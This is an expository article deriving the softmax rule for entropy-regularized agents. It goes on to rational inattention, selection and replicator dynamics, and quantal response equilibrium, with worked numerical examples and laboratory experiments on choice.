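# Entropy-regularized agents: how noisy choice affects which agents survive selection, and how predictable they are

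## Noisy choice and selection: the basic ideas

An entropy-regularized agent chooses at random, but it takes better options more often than worse ones and never picks any option with certainty. Its objective combines its expected payoff with a term for how random its choices are. This randomness is usually measured by entropy, which gives the agent its name. Several fields have arrived at such agents, mostly independently. Economists get them by assuming that attention takes effort, game theorists by assuming that players make errors, and machine-learning researchers by adding a bonus for randomness to the objective on which they train robots and language models. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) lists six independent derivations of the same formula, the oldest by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959.

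Selection is any process in which types that do better become a larger share of a population, a market or a set of copies. A noisy agent that takes the worse of two options one time in eight gives up payoff, so a rival that always takes the better one can crowd it out. In other settings, the noisy agent outlasts that rival. Telling these settings apart requires a rule for noisy choice and a model of selection, which are mathematically almost the same.

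### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Take an agent with two actions, left and right, that goes left with probability p. The entropy of its choice is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Using natural logarithms gives entropy in nats. An agent that always goes left has zero entropy, while one that flips a fair coin has ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum for two actions. An agent that goes left 88% of the time has 0.365 nats, a little over half the maximum. With n actions, the sum runs over all n and the maximum is ln n.

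KL divergence measures how far one distribution p is from another, r:

D(p‖r) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/r(a)].

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Most of what follows relies on this fact, which is called Gibbs' inequality. The divergence from the 88/12 agent to the fair coin is 0.328 nats, which is 0.693 minus 0.365, because KL divergence against a uniform reference always equals the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy. KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions can change it, in this case to 0.434. It is infinite if r gives probability zero to something that p sometimes does.

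Mutual information needs a second variable, the situation S in which the agent acts. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, left is the better action in one and right in the other, and the agent picks the better action 88% of the time in both. Somebody who cannot see the situation finds the agent going left and right equally often, so the entropy of the action, H(A), is 0.693. Somebody who can see the situation faces only H(A|S), the entropy that remains once S is known, which is 0.365. The gap is the mutual information:

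I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S) = 0.328 nats.

It is how much the situation reveals about the action and, since the quantity is symmetric, how much the action reveals about the situation.

### Deriving the softmax rule

Now attach a value Q(a) to each action and let the agent pick its probabilities p so as to maximize expected value plus α times entropy:

Σ p(a) Q(a) + α H(p).

The weight α is the temperature. One could solve this with Lagrange multipliers, but *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) has a shorter route, which also delivers the value of the optimum. Write out the entropy and take α outside, so that the objective reads α Σ p(a) [Q(a)/α − ln p(a)]. Next define Z = Σ exp(Q(a)/α), and b(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z. The numbers b(a) are positive and sum to one, so b is itself a probability distribution, and Q(a)/α equals ln b(a) + ln Z. Substituting this in, the objective becomes

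α ln Z − α D(p‖b).

Only the divergence depends on p, and by Gibbs' inequality it is smallest, at zero, when p equals b. The best the agent can do is therefore

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/α),

which is the softmax rule (other names for it are logit and Boltzmann choice), and what it gets by doing so is α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α).

Suppose left is worth 1, right is worth 0, and α = 0.5. The weights are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, so the agent goes left with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, which is the 88% given above. The optimal value of the objective is 0.5 × ln 8.39 = 1.063, of which 0.881 is expected payoff and 0.183 is the entropy bonus. Always going left would score 1, and flipping a coin would score 0.847. At α = 0.1 the agent goes right about once in 22,000 choices, and at α = 5 it goes left only 55% of the time.

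So the agent does better by its own objective but gets a payoff of 0.88 when it could have had 1. More generally, Pitis proves that in any finite decision problem with discounting, raising the temperature never raises the payoff the agent collects. The result assumes that the agent already knows the correct values and that nobody reacts to its randomness. Noise can therefore be favoured only if one of these assumptions fails, or if success is measured by something other than expected payoff.

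Why exponentials, when plenty of other rules also favour better actions? Pitis rests the case on a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two actions should depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on the menu. With three actions, the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c must equal the odds of a against c. Value differences add up along that chain while odds multiply, and the only increasing function that turns sums into products is the exponential. (With two actions there is no chain, and many other rules pass.)

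The principle is not always sensible. Pitis considers a language model with eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the paraphrases a total probability of 91% and the one distinct reply 9%, only because it treats each paraphrase as a separate option. The temperature α is also meaningful only relative to the units of payoff, since doubling both α and every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

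A common variant replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for straying from a reference policy r. The agent maximizes Σ p(a) Q(a) − α D(p‖r), and the same manipulation gives

p(a) = r(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ r(a′) exp(Q(a′)/α).

The optimal value is α times the logarithm of that denominator, as in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017). If r is uniform, the penalty differs from the entropy bonus only by the constant α ln n, so the agent's choices are the same. If the reference policy instead goes left only one time in ten, then with the values and temperature of the example the agent goes left 45% of the time, compared with 88% with a uniform reference. The agent never takes an action that the reference never takes, however good that action is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings, usually uses this penalty, and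 the reference is typically the model before that training.

### Two agents with the same exponentials

So far the reference has been fixed. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) optimizes the reference too. For any given policy, the reference that minimizes the average KL penalty is the agent's overall frequency of actions across all situations. With this reference, the average penalty equals the mutual information I(S;A).

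An agent with that penalty is the agent of rational inattention, the economists' theory in which people choose how much to learn before acting and pay more the more they learn. Written side by side, the objectives look like close relatives:

- entropy bonus: expected value + α H(A|S)
- rational inattention: expected value − α I(S;A) = expected value + α H(A|S) − α H(A)

The two agents differ only in the last term, and an observer who watched only the problem with two situations could not tell them apart. In that problem, by symmetry, the inattentive agent takes each action half the time overall, so its reference is uniform and it too picks the better action 88% of the time.

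If left is instead worth 1 and right 0 in every situation, the agent with the entropy bonus still goes right 12% of the time, however long it learns. The inattentive agent always goes left, because it has nothing to find out and always going left uses no information. The procedure that Leibfried and Grau-Moya use to compute the optimum converges to this policy. It alternates between updating the policy for the current reference and resetting the reference to the policy's overall action frequencies. Starting from a coin flip, the probability of left rises from 0.5 to 0.881, 0.982 and then 0.998, with the odds multiplied by 7.39 each time. The inattentive agent is noisy only about things that depend on the situation and that it has not learned, while the agent with the bonus is noisy even when it knows which action is better.

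### Selection as a softmax that cools

That sequence, with odds growing by a constant factor every round, is also what selection produces. The standard model is the replicator equation, which *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) credits to Taylor and Jonker in 1978. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in a population, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the average fitness. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

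Types that do better than average gain share and types that do worse lose it, in proportion to the share they already have. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, point out that the shares can represent the make-up of a population, the mix of strategies in play, or one reasoner's degrees of belief in rival hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence and then rescales, and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that this is a special case of the replicator rule in discrete time.

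For discrete rounds a convenient version multiplies each type's share by exp(ηfᵢ) and rescales so that the shares sum to one. The constant η is the strength of selection. Now run it for t rounds. The multiplications pile up, and the share of type i is proportional to

xᵢ(0) × exp(ηt × average fitness of i so far).

This is the KL-penalized softmax again, with the starting shares as the reference policy, average fitness as the value, and a temperature of 1/(ηt), which falls towards zero as the rounds go by. *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games* (2024) proves the equivalence in discrete time for players who reweight their strategies after every round of a game. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) derives the continuous version by differentiating a softmax of accumulated payoffs, which gives the replicator equation.

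If two types start in equal numbers, with fitness 1 and 0 and η = 0.1, the better type makes up 88% of the population after 20 rounds, the same figure as for the single chooser at α = 0.5. After 100 rounds, the worse type is down to one in 22,000. This could have happened without any individual ever acting at random. An outsider who draws one member at round 20 and watches it act once sees the same odds as with a noisy agent at α = 0.5. The outsider would have to watch the same member twice to start to tell the difference.

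The cooling happens only if no new variation arises. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) sets out the textbook biology before adapting it to AI systems that design their successors. Without mutation, average fitness rises every generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, until only the fittest of the original types remain. With mutation, average fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise. Mutations usually lower fitness while selection raises it, and the population settles where the two balance. It need not settle on the highest fitness peak. Mutant offspring of a type on a tall, narrow peak tend to be much less fit, so a type on a lower but broader peak can outcompete it. Biologists call this effect survival of the flattest, and experiments on viruses have confirmed it.

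Forgetting also keeps an agent's temperature from falling to zero. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield model a single agent that applies softmax to its memory of past rewards, which fades at a steady rate. The agent's choice probabilities follow the replicator equation with one extra term, which raises the probability of rare actions. With perfect memory, the agent ends up taking only the best action. With fading memory, it settles at a softmax whose temperature is the rate of forgetting divided by the rate of adaptation. One of their examples has three actions worth 0.33, −1.17 and 0.83, an adaptation rate of 0.1 and a forgetting rate of 0.3. The temperature is therefore 3, and the formula gives long-run probabilities of about 36%, 22% and 42%, so the agent only slightly prefers the best action, however much experience it gains.

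The discussion so far leaves fitness undefined, and its definition matters a great deal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues keep the replicator equation but replace the usual expected payoff with one that is linear in the logarithms of the opponent's action probabilities. This reverses the direction of selection in every game where one strategy is better whatever the opponent does. Cooperation takes over in the prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting always earns a player more. In a game where cooperating is best for everybody, the population ends in mutual defection. Even if this payoff seems unnatural, these results show that changing the definition of fitness can reverse which strategy survives.

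### Growth that compounds

When fitness fluctuates from one period to the next, a population's long-run growth depends on the product of its growth factors, and their average is a poor guide to that product. The same is true of reinvested money. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) gives an example in which a population either doubles or shrinks to a third each generation, with even odds. The average factor is 7/6, which suggests growth. But over a long run about half the generations are good and half bad, and one of each multiplies the population by 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. After 20 generations the expected size is about 22 times the starting size, while the typical population, with ten good generations and ten bad, has shrunk to 1/58 of its starting size. The expected size is large because a few rare, lucky histories produce enormous populations.

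Taking logarithms solves this problem. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, write the population size after T periods as the starting size times a product of growth factors A. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and if the periods are independent, the law of large numbers says that the sum divided by T approaches the expected value of ln A with probability one. This expected value is the long-run growth rate, which in the example is ½ ln(2/3), or about −0.20 per generation. If several types start out together, the one with the highest rate almost surely comes to dominate. The discrete rule of the previous section applies without adjustment if fitness is ln A and η is 1, and the average in its exponent then converges to the long-run growth rate.

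Rivoire and Leibler describe a horse race that shows how badly the average can mislead. Two horses are equally likely to win. A winning bet on the first returns three times the stake, a winning bet on the second returns half the stake, and a losing bet returns nothing. Always betting everything on the first horse maximizes expected wealth, but it ruins the bettor the first time the second horse wins, so the chance of surviving T races is (1/2)^T. A bettor who splits the stake between the horses still loses money at these odds, but no single race can ruin him.

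The geometric mean, which governs compound growth, is roughly the ordinary mean minus the variance divided by twice the mean. A type can therefore gain by making its returns steadier, even if their average falls somewhat. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (2011) gives this approximation but adds that the geometric mean alone is often misleading, partly because it matters whether members of a population share the same luck. In the doubling example, every member had the same good or bad generation, so the risk was shared. If a million cells each drew their own luck instead, the good and bad draws would nearly cancel within each generation, and the total would grow each time by very nearly 7/6, the ordinary average. Harris combines the two means in one measure of a lineage's success, taking an ordinary average over the members within each generation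 and then a geometric mean across generations. Random choice by the members of a lineage can turn shared risk into something closer to independent risk, which is one way noise can benefit the lineage.

### Where the noise sits

Noise can occur in an agent's decisions, in copying, or in learning. With decision noise, a forager knows which patch is better but goes to the other one 12% of the time. With copying noise, the forager's offspring inherit an error rate of 15% instead of 12%, or some quite different habit. With learning noise, the forager compares two patches and sometimes switches to the poorer one, either for good or until the next comparison. The three are easy to confuse because they may all use the same exponential formula. But decision noise is a trait that selection can act on, copying noise creates variation for selection to act on, and learning noise changes which habits an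 agent ends up with.

*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models noise as random changes of strategy, not as misread signals or slips in play. Its simulated players exchange signals and then decide whether to give up some payoff so that the other player gains more than they lose. At each update, a player either copies a neighbour, with a higher probability if the neighbour's payoff was higher, or with a small probability adopts one of the eight possible strategies at random. On grids and similar networks, cooperation peaked when about one update in a thousand was random. Random adoption hardly helped in a population where everybody met everybody, so the benefit depends on combining it with local interaction.

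*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) treats learning noise as the inherited trait. A player compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned and switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gain)), where β is its sensitivity to payoffs. Offspring inherit β, occasionally with a small copying error. In the prisoner's dilemma, β often rose without limit, so selection removed the noise. In the snowdrift game, where each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, β often settled at a finite value. Noise can help there by making a player leave the worse role despite a small immediate loss. For example, a noisy learner (β = 2) may be earning 0.1 by cooperating while a sensitive opponent (β = 16) defects. Defecting would earn it 0, but the loss is so small that it still switches with probability 0.45. Both players are then defecting, and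 the sensitive one responds by cooperating. The noisy player now has the better role, and because switching would lose it 0.5, it does so with probability only 0.27. Over time it spends more rounds in the better role and earns more than its more accurate opponent, even though the model does not penalize thinking.

The remaining questions for each kind of agent are whether it persists and how well an observer can predict it. Persistence depends on long-run growth relative to rivals, and therefore on who shares the risk, how others respond to the noise, and whether anything replenishes the variety that selection uses up. An observer who sees the situation and knows the agent's choice probabilities still has H(A|S) nats of uncertainty per decision, which an entropy bonus rewards the agent for increasing. For an observer who cannot see the situation, the uncertainty is H(A).

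## A chooser who pays for information

An inattentive agent makes mistakes because avoiding them would be a greater burden than making them. The economist Christopher Sims formalized this idea in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), where people's actions depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity, a measure of how much information a channel can carry. People with such a channel respond to news sluggishly, much as they would if every change of plan carried a penalty.

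A chooser whose channel has a hard limit can't attend more closely when more is at stake. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, therefore give information a cost instead of a limit. They defend the use of entropy with the example of a chooser who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed fee each. The expected total fee is proportional to the expected fall in entropy.

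### The Matějka–McKay formula

The chooser faces options whose payoffs v(a,s) depend on a state s that it cannot see. It starts from prior beliefs μ(s), may buy any signal about the state, and pays α for each nat of uncertainty that the signal removes on average. (Matějka and McKay write λ for this price.)

The chooser never acquires two different signals that lead to the same action, because telling them apart would increase its information penalty without changing what it does. Each signal can therefore be treated as a recommendation to take one particular action. The penalty is then α times the mutual information between state and action, and the chooser can pick its choice probabilities P(a|s) directly.

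Let P⁰(a) be the unconditional probability of action a, that is, how often the chooser takes it across all states. Since mutual information is the average KL penalty against the best reference, which is P⁰, the chooser can treat P⁰ as one more thing to optimize and maximize

Σ μ(s) [Σ P(a|s) v(a,s) − α D(P(·|s)‖P⁰)].

With P⁰ held fixed, each state is a separate choice with a KL penalty, and the solution is the penalized softmax:

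P(a|s) = P⁰(a) exp(v(a,s)/α) / Σ P⁰(b) exp(v(b,s)/α).

This is the Matějka–McKay theorem. The choice probabilities are softmax weights multiplied by each option's unconditional probability, P⁰. If the options all look alike in advance, P⁰ is uniform and the formula reduces to ordinary softmax.

In other cases the chooser has to find P⁰. Let R(a) be the average over states of the ratio exp(v(a,s)/α) / Σ_b P⁰(b) exp(v(b,s)/α). At the optimum, R(a) equals 1 for every action the chooser sometimes takes and is at most 1 for every action it never takes. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, stresses the second condition because "always take a" satisfies the first for any a, however bad.

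### A train and a bus

Suppose a commuter can take a train, worth 0.5 for certain, or a bus, worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow. The bus is fast on one morning in four, and the commuter can look into it before leaving. Let x = exp(1/(2α)). The formula and Bayes' rule together imply that whenever the commuter boards the bus, it is fast with probability x/(1+x), and whenever the commuter takes the train, the bus would have been fast with probability 1/(1+x). These two beliefs must average out to the prior of 0.25, which determines how often the commuter takes the bus:

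P⁰(bus) = [0.25(1+x) − 1] / (x − 1).

| Cost α | Takes the bus when fast | Takes the bus when slow | Takes the bus overall | Information (nats) | Payoff before cost | Payoff after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.2% | 25% | 0.522 | 0.622 | 0.569 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 2.7% | 17% | 0.197 | 0.565 | 0.516 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At the middle cost, the commuter misses 39% of the fast buses but boards only 2.7% of the slow ones, because the train is the better choice for someone with no information.

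At the high cost, the commuter no longer gathers information and always takes the train. The cost at which this starts comes from setting P⁰(train) = 1 in the condition for actions never taken. The condition becomes 0.25x + 0.75/x ≤ 1, which holds when x is at most 3, or α is at least 1/(2 ln 3) = 0.455. As the cost of information rises, the two beliefs on which the commuter acts move towards each other. At α = 0.455 the lower one reaches 25%, the commuter's initial belief, and gathering information is no longer worthwhile. The randomness of the commuter's choice therefore grows with the cost at first and then vanishes, so past the threshold the commuter is perfectly predictable.

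By contrast, an agent with an entropy bonus at α = 0.5 knows for certain whether the bus is fast, yet it still boards 27% of slow buses and misses 27% of fast ones. Its average payoff is 0.491, slightly less than that of the commuter who never looks.

Whether selection favors the inattentive commuter depends on whether getting information uses up the resources that make a type multiply, such as energy, time or profit. At α = 0.25, a rival who always found out the truth would collect 0.625 but use 0.141 to get the information, leaving 0.484. The noisy commuter keeps 0.516, more than both this rival and the one who always takes the train. If the information uses up those resources, a population of fully informed rivals would lose ground to the noisy type. If the resources for it come from elsewhere, the fully informed type wins, 0.625 to 0.565.

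### Options that never get a look

*Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows that a rationally inattentive agent forms a consideration set, a subset of the options, and never chooses anything outside it. The bus at α = 0.5 is an example of this. Marketing researchers usually assume such sets, but here they follow from the cost of information.

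Dean works out a case in which exactly one of several goods is of high quality. In an example with four goods, the prior chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the high-quality good is worth 1 and the rest 0. At α = 0.5 the agent considers all four, though the last only just qualifies. At α = 1 it considers three and picks them 64%, 33% and 3% of the time. At α = 2 it considers two, and above about 3.5 it always takes the favourite. At α = 1, whichever good the agent picks turns out to be the right one 52% of the time. A long shot has to look as likely to be right as the favourite before the agent will take it, so it seldom takes one.

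In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected to the way softmax treats duplicate options, an objection now known as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. A traveller who is indifferent between a train and a bus takes each half the time. If a second bus is added that differs only in colour, softmax gives each of the three a third, so the train's share falls even though the new bus is a duplicate. (Pitis's ten paraphrased replies cause the same problem for language models.) Matějka and McKay prove that an inattentive agent who knows in advance that two options are duplicates treats them as one. The train keeps its half, and the two buses share the other half in any proportion.

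Their result extends to options that are merely similar. Suppose each bus is fast with probability one half, the train is worth 0.5, and the correlation between the buses' speeds varies. With perfect correlation, the buses together get half the trips. As the correlation falls, at least one bus is more likely to be fast, and the traveller spends more attention on telling the buses apart. At α = 0.4 and any correlation below about −0.31, the traveller never takes the train. With a correlation of −0.4, both buses are slow on 15% of mornings and the train would have been best, but checking for that is not worth the attention it takes.

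### Attention or taste

An older explanation of softmax attributes the noise to people's tastes. In a random-utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a random shock to how much the person likes it that day. The person knows both and picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities follow softmax.

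Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, prove that the two explanations match far beyond softmax. Start from almost any joint distribution of taste shocks, and let W(v) be the expected utility of the best option when the fixed values are v. Then W can also be written as the maximum, over choice probabilities p, of

Σ pᵢvᵢ + Ω(p),

and the maximizing p are the person's actual choice probabilities. The distribution of the shocks determines the function Ω. For extreme value shocks, Ω is Shannon entropy, and for other shocks it is what Fosgerau and colleagues call a generalized entropy. Now build an information cost from Ω in the usual way, as Ω of the average choice probabilities minus the average of Ω across states. An inattentive agent with this cost makes exactly the choices of the person with random tastes, once the option values have shifted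 by an amount that depends on P⁰.

With the Shannon cost, the shift is α ln P⁰(a), which can be large. The commuter has no extra liking for trains and only knows that most buses are slow. Yet an analyst who fitted a taste model to the commuter's choices at α = 0.25 would get a perfect fit and conclude that the commuter likes trains by 0.39 more than the payoffs warrant. Even with a complete record of choices in every state of one problem, the analyst could not tell whether the noise comes from attention or from taste.

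The generalized costs also let an agent that studies one option learn about similar ones. In a simulation with five options of random value, Fosgerau and colleagues compared the Shannon cost with one that groups the options into a nest of three and a nest of two. Under the Shannon cost, the agent chose each option 20% of the time and found the best one 28% of the time. With nests, it chose each option in the larger group 22% of the time and each in the smaller group 17% of the time, and it found the best one 35% of the time. The options were equally good on average, so these differences came from the structure of the cost.

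The equivalence holds only within a single choice problem, because P⁰ changes with the menu and the prior, while a person's tastes presumably do not. For example, the commuter at α = 0.5 never takes the bus in the original problem. Adding a third option, worth 1 if the bus is slow and −1 if it is fast, makes it worth finding out how fast the bus is, and a commuter who learns that it is fast may as well take it. The commuter now takes the bus on 28% of mornings, including 95% of those on which it is fast. No random-utility model with stable tastes allows this, because in such a model a new option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

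### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018) tested that difference in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. They showed students at New York University and Columbia 100 balls on a screen, some red and some blue, and the payoff of each action depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could always be right, and a few students did. Each student faced the same problem 50 to 75 times, with the balls in new positions, so Dean and Neligh could estimate how often a student chose each action in each state.

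In Dean and Neligh's first experiment, 28 students saw a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls. A safe action earned 50 points, and a second action earned slightly more if there were 51 and less if there were 49. When there were 51, students chose the second action 28% of the time. That share rose to 56% when Dean and Neligh added a third action, which earned 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. For these students, the increase rules out random utility and any model in which people receive a signal of fixed quality.

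In the second experiment, accuracy rose with the reward for a correct answer, but much less than the Shannon cost predicts. Among 52 students, it rose from 67% when a correct answer was worth 5 points to 75% when it was worth 95. For 81% of the students, Dean and Neligh found no significant departure from optimal attention under some cost of information, though not necessarily the Shannon cost. With two equally likely states, the Shannon cost implies that the odds of a correct answer are exp(reward/α), where α is the cost per nat, so 67% accuracy at 5 points implies a cost of about 7 points per nat. At that cost, students playing for 40 points should have erred once in about 290 tries, but they erred 29% of the time. Accuracy at 95 points implies a cost of about 86 points per nat. Pooling students with different costs would flatten the average response, but individual students' accuracy also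 rose too little. In 221 comparisons between reward levels, it rose significantly less than predicted in 66 and significantly more in 8. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (Caplin and Dean, 2013) had already reported the same weak response.

The prediction that people stop looking did better. A third experiment, with 54 students, made one state increasingly likely. Dean and Neligh used each student's choices at even odds to calculate the prior beyond which that student should stop looking and always choose the action that suited the likelier state. Depending on the prior, between 33% and 46% of the students clearly past their threshold did so, compared with 3% to 14% of those clearly short of it. More than half of those past the threshold still sometimes chose the other action, but some of those choices may have come on trials that happened to be easy,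 so these figures may understate how well the prediction holds.

In a fourth experiment, 23 students judged whether more than 50 balls were red. The number of red balls was drawn from between 8 and 20 equally likely values around that threshold. A correct answer earned $10 whatever the count, so under the Shannon cost, accuracy should be the same at 51 red balls as at 60. Instead, it rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball further from 50. In the published version of *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) also conclude that people adjust their attention as the theory predicts, but that a cost linear in mutual information does not fit the data.

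### States that are hard to tell apart

The fourth experiment confirmed an objection that theorists had already raised to the Shannon cost. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) describes the objection as being that this cost leaves no room for the fact that similar things are harder to tell apart. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (2022), by Caplin, Dean and Leahy, distinguishes the Shannon cost from others in a broad family of information costs by two properties. The first is that a modest change in the prior does not change the beliefs on which people act, and the third experiment gave this mixed support. The second, which gives rise to the objection, is that people learn nothing about differences between states that do not affect what they earn.

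Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford answer it by grouping the states into overlapping neighbourhoods. In the version that Dean and Neligh fit to their data, one neighbourhood contains every count and each pair of adjacent counts forms another. For each neighbourhood, the chooser pays for what the signal would reveal to somebody who already knew that the state lay there, weighted by the probability that it does. A signal that flips from "fewer" to "more" exactly between 50 and 51 costs a lot because it reveals a great deal to somebody who knows that the count is one of those two. Letting accuracy change gradually costs less, because halving a small difference between the signals for two adjacent counts cuts the cost of separating them to about a quarter. The model therefore produces the graded accuracy that the students showed. Hébert and Woodford also derive the cost from a process in which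 people gather evidence bit by bit.

In *The Cost of Information* (2023), Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz require a second, independent look to cost as much as the first. Suppose two states are equally likely and a glance identifies the right one 75% of the time. Under the Shannon cost, the first glance costs 0.131 nats, but a second, independent glance adds only 0.099, about a quarter less. This is odd for somebody looking at a screen of balls, since the second glance is as much work as the first. Together with a few further conditions, the equal-cost requirement implies that the cost is a weighted sum of KL divergences between the signal distributions that different states produce, with one weight for each ordered pair of states. A modeller can give heavier weights to pairs of states that are close together. Under this cost, certainty is infinitely costly, which is hard to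 reconcile with the students who simply counted the balls.

Neighbourhoods alone do not resolve the weak response to rewards, because that experiment had only two states. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, reports joint fits to the second and fourth experiments, using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, where lower scores are better. The Shannon cost scores 1689, neighbourhoods 738, and neighbourhoods with a generalized entropy 421. In the 2018 working paper, neighbourhoods alone gave no improvement (1690), while the combination scored 647. The combination fits best in both sources, but how much each part contributes is less certain.

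### Not knowing what is on the menu

Researchers still use the Shannon cost because it is convenient. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) applies it to people who may forget to cancel a free trial. The cost of attention is the KL divergence of their chance of remembering from a coin flip, so remembering half the time has zero cost, which seems too optimistic.

*Inattention to States and Characteristics* (Engh, 2026) changes what the agent has to learn. It considers a household choosing between a high-coverage and a low-coverage health insurance contract. The household may be unsure of its own health risk, of which contract is which, or of both. The standard model treats these cases alike, because in each one the household needs only a signal of which contract to take, and acquiring that signal takes the same amount of attention. But better forecasts of illness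 would help a household that is unsure of its risk, while a clearer brochure would help one that knows its risk but is unsure which contract is which.

Engh adds a charge for departing from the mix of contract types that the market offers. With φ(c) for the share of type c in the market and w, between 0 and 1, for the weight on that charge, the choice probabilities are proportional to

φ(c)^w × P⁰(c)^(1−w) × exp(v(c,s)/α).

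This is the Matějka–McKay formula at w = 0 and the softmax with a fixed reference at w = 1, so Engh's household lies between an agent whose habits adapt fully to its circumstances and one whose habits do not adapt at all. For any w strictly between the two, the optimum is unique and consideration sets disappear, because the household picks every type on the market some of the time, even one that is worse in every state. With α = 0.5, w = 0.5, a better type worth 1 and a worse type worth 0, the household picks the worse type 1.8% of the time when the market has equal numbers of both, and 14% of the time when nine contracts in ten are of the worse type.

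## Players who make mistakes: from laboratory games to self-play

Unlike a commuter deciding whether to take the bus, a player in a game faces someone who is trying to anticipate their choice, so one player's mistakes change what the other should do. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which every player responds noisily to the others and has correct beliefs about their noisy play. QRE loosens Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, in which each player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's.

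### A fixed point of noisy replies

In most applications, each player applies the softmax rule to the expected payoffs of its actions, which depend on the other players' choice probabilities. The other players do the same, so their probabilities depend on this player's. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point of this process, meaning a set of choice probabilities that stays the same when every player responds to it.

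A common example is asymmetric matching pennies. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Call the players Row and Column, and let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up earns Row 4q on average and Down earns 1 − q, so Up is better by 5q − 1. Left earns Column 1 − p and Right earns p, so Left is better by 1 − 2p. In a Nash equilibrium of this game neither player can have a better action, because a player who had one would always take it, and the other would then change course. Both differences must be zero, which gives p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. In a QRE, by contrast,

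p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5q − 1)/α)) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2p)/α)).

No neat formula solves this pair of equations, but at α = 1 the players can find the answer by taking turns. If Column starts with Left half the time, Row responds with Up 82% of the time. Column responds to that with Left 35% of the time, Row comes down to 68%, Column goes up to 41%, and the swings shrink until play settles at Up 0.72 and Left 0.39. (At α = 0.5 the same procedure never settles, because each reply overshoots. AI researchers run into this problem on a larger scale.)

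| Temperature α | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row's mix has to keep Column indifferent, so it depends on Column's payoffs and not on Row's own. If Row's prize when Row plays Up and Column plays Left rises from 1 to 4, Row still plays Up 50% of the time, but Column cuts Left from 50% to 20%, even though Column's payoffs haven't changed.

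Under the softmax rule, Column plays each action half the time when the two are equally good. It plays Left less than half the time only if Left earns less, which requires Row to play Up more than half the time. Row's larger prize therefore affects Row's own behaviour. Row plays Up most often, 73% of the time, near α = 0.7, and less often at lower temperatures, where a smaller difference in payoffs is enough to shift Column's choices.

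Both players earn more at the QRE with α = 1 than at the Nash equilibrium. Row gets 1.30 instead of 0.80, and Column gets 0.55 instead of 0.50. Both can gain because their payoffs add up to 4 at Up and Left and to 1 everywhere else, and the noisy players land on Up and Left 28% of the time instead of 10%. This is consistent with Pitis's result that a higher temperature never raises an agent's payoff when the values of the actions are held fixed. Each player's own noise still lowers its payoff here. If the other player's choice probabilities stayed the same, Row would earn 1.56 by always playing Up, and Column would earn 0.72 by always playing Right.

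### Two laboratory games

People respond to their own prizes. In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had subjects play a version of matching pennies in which one of the row player's prizes was eight times the base amount and every other prize was the base amount or twice that. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses the row with the big prize 50% of the time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) recounts that 96% of the subjects chose that row.

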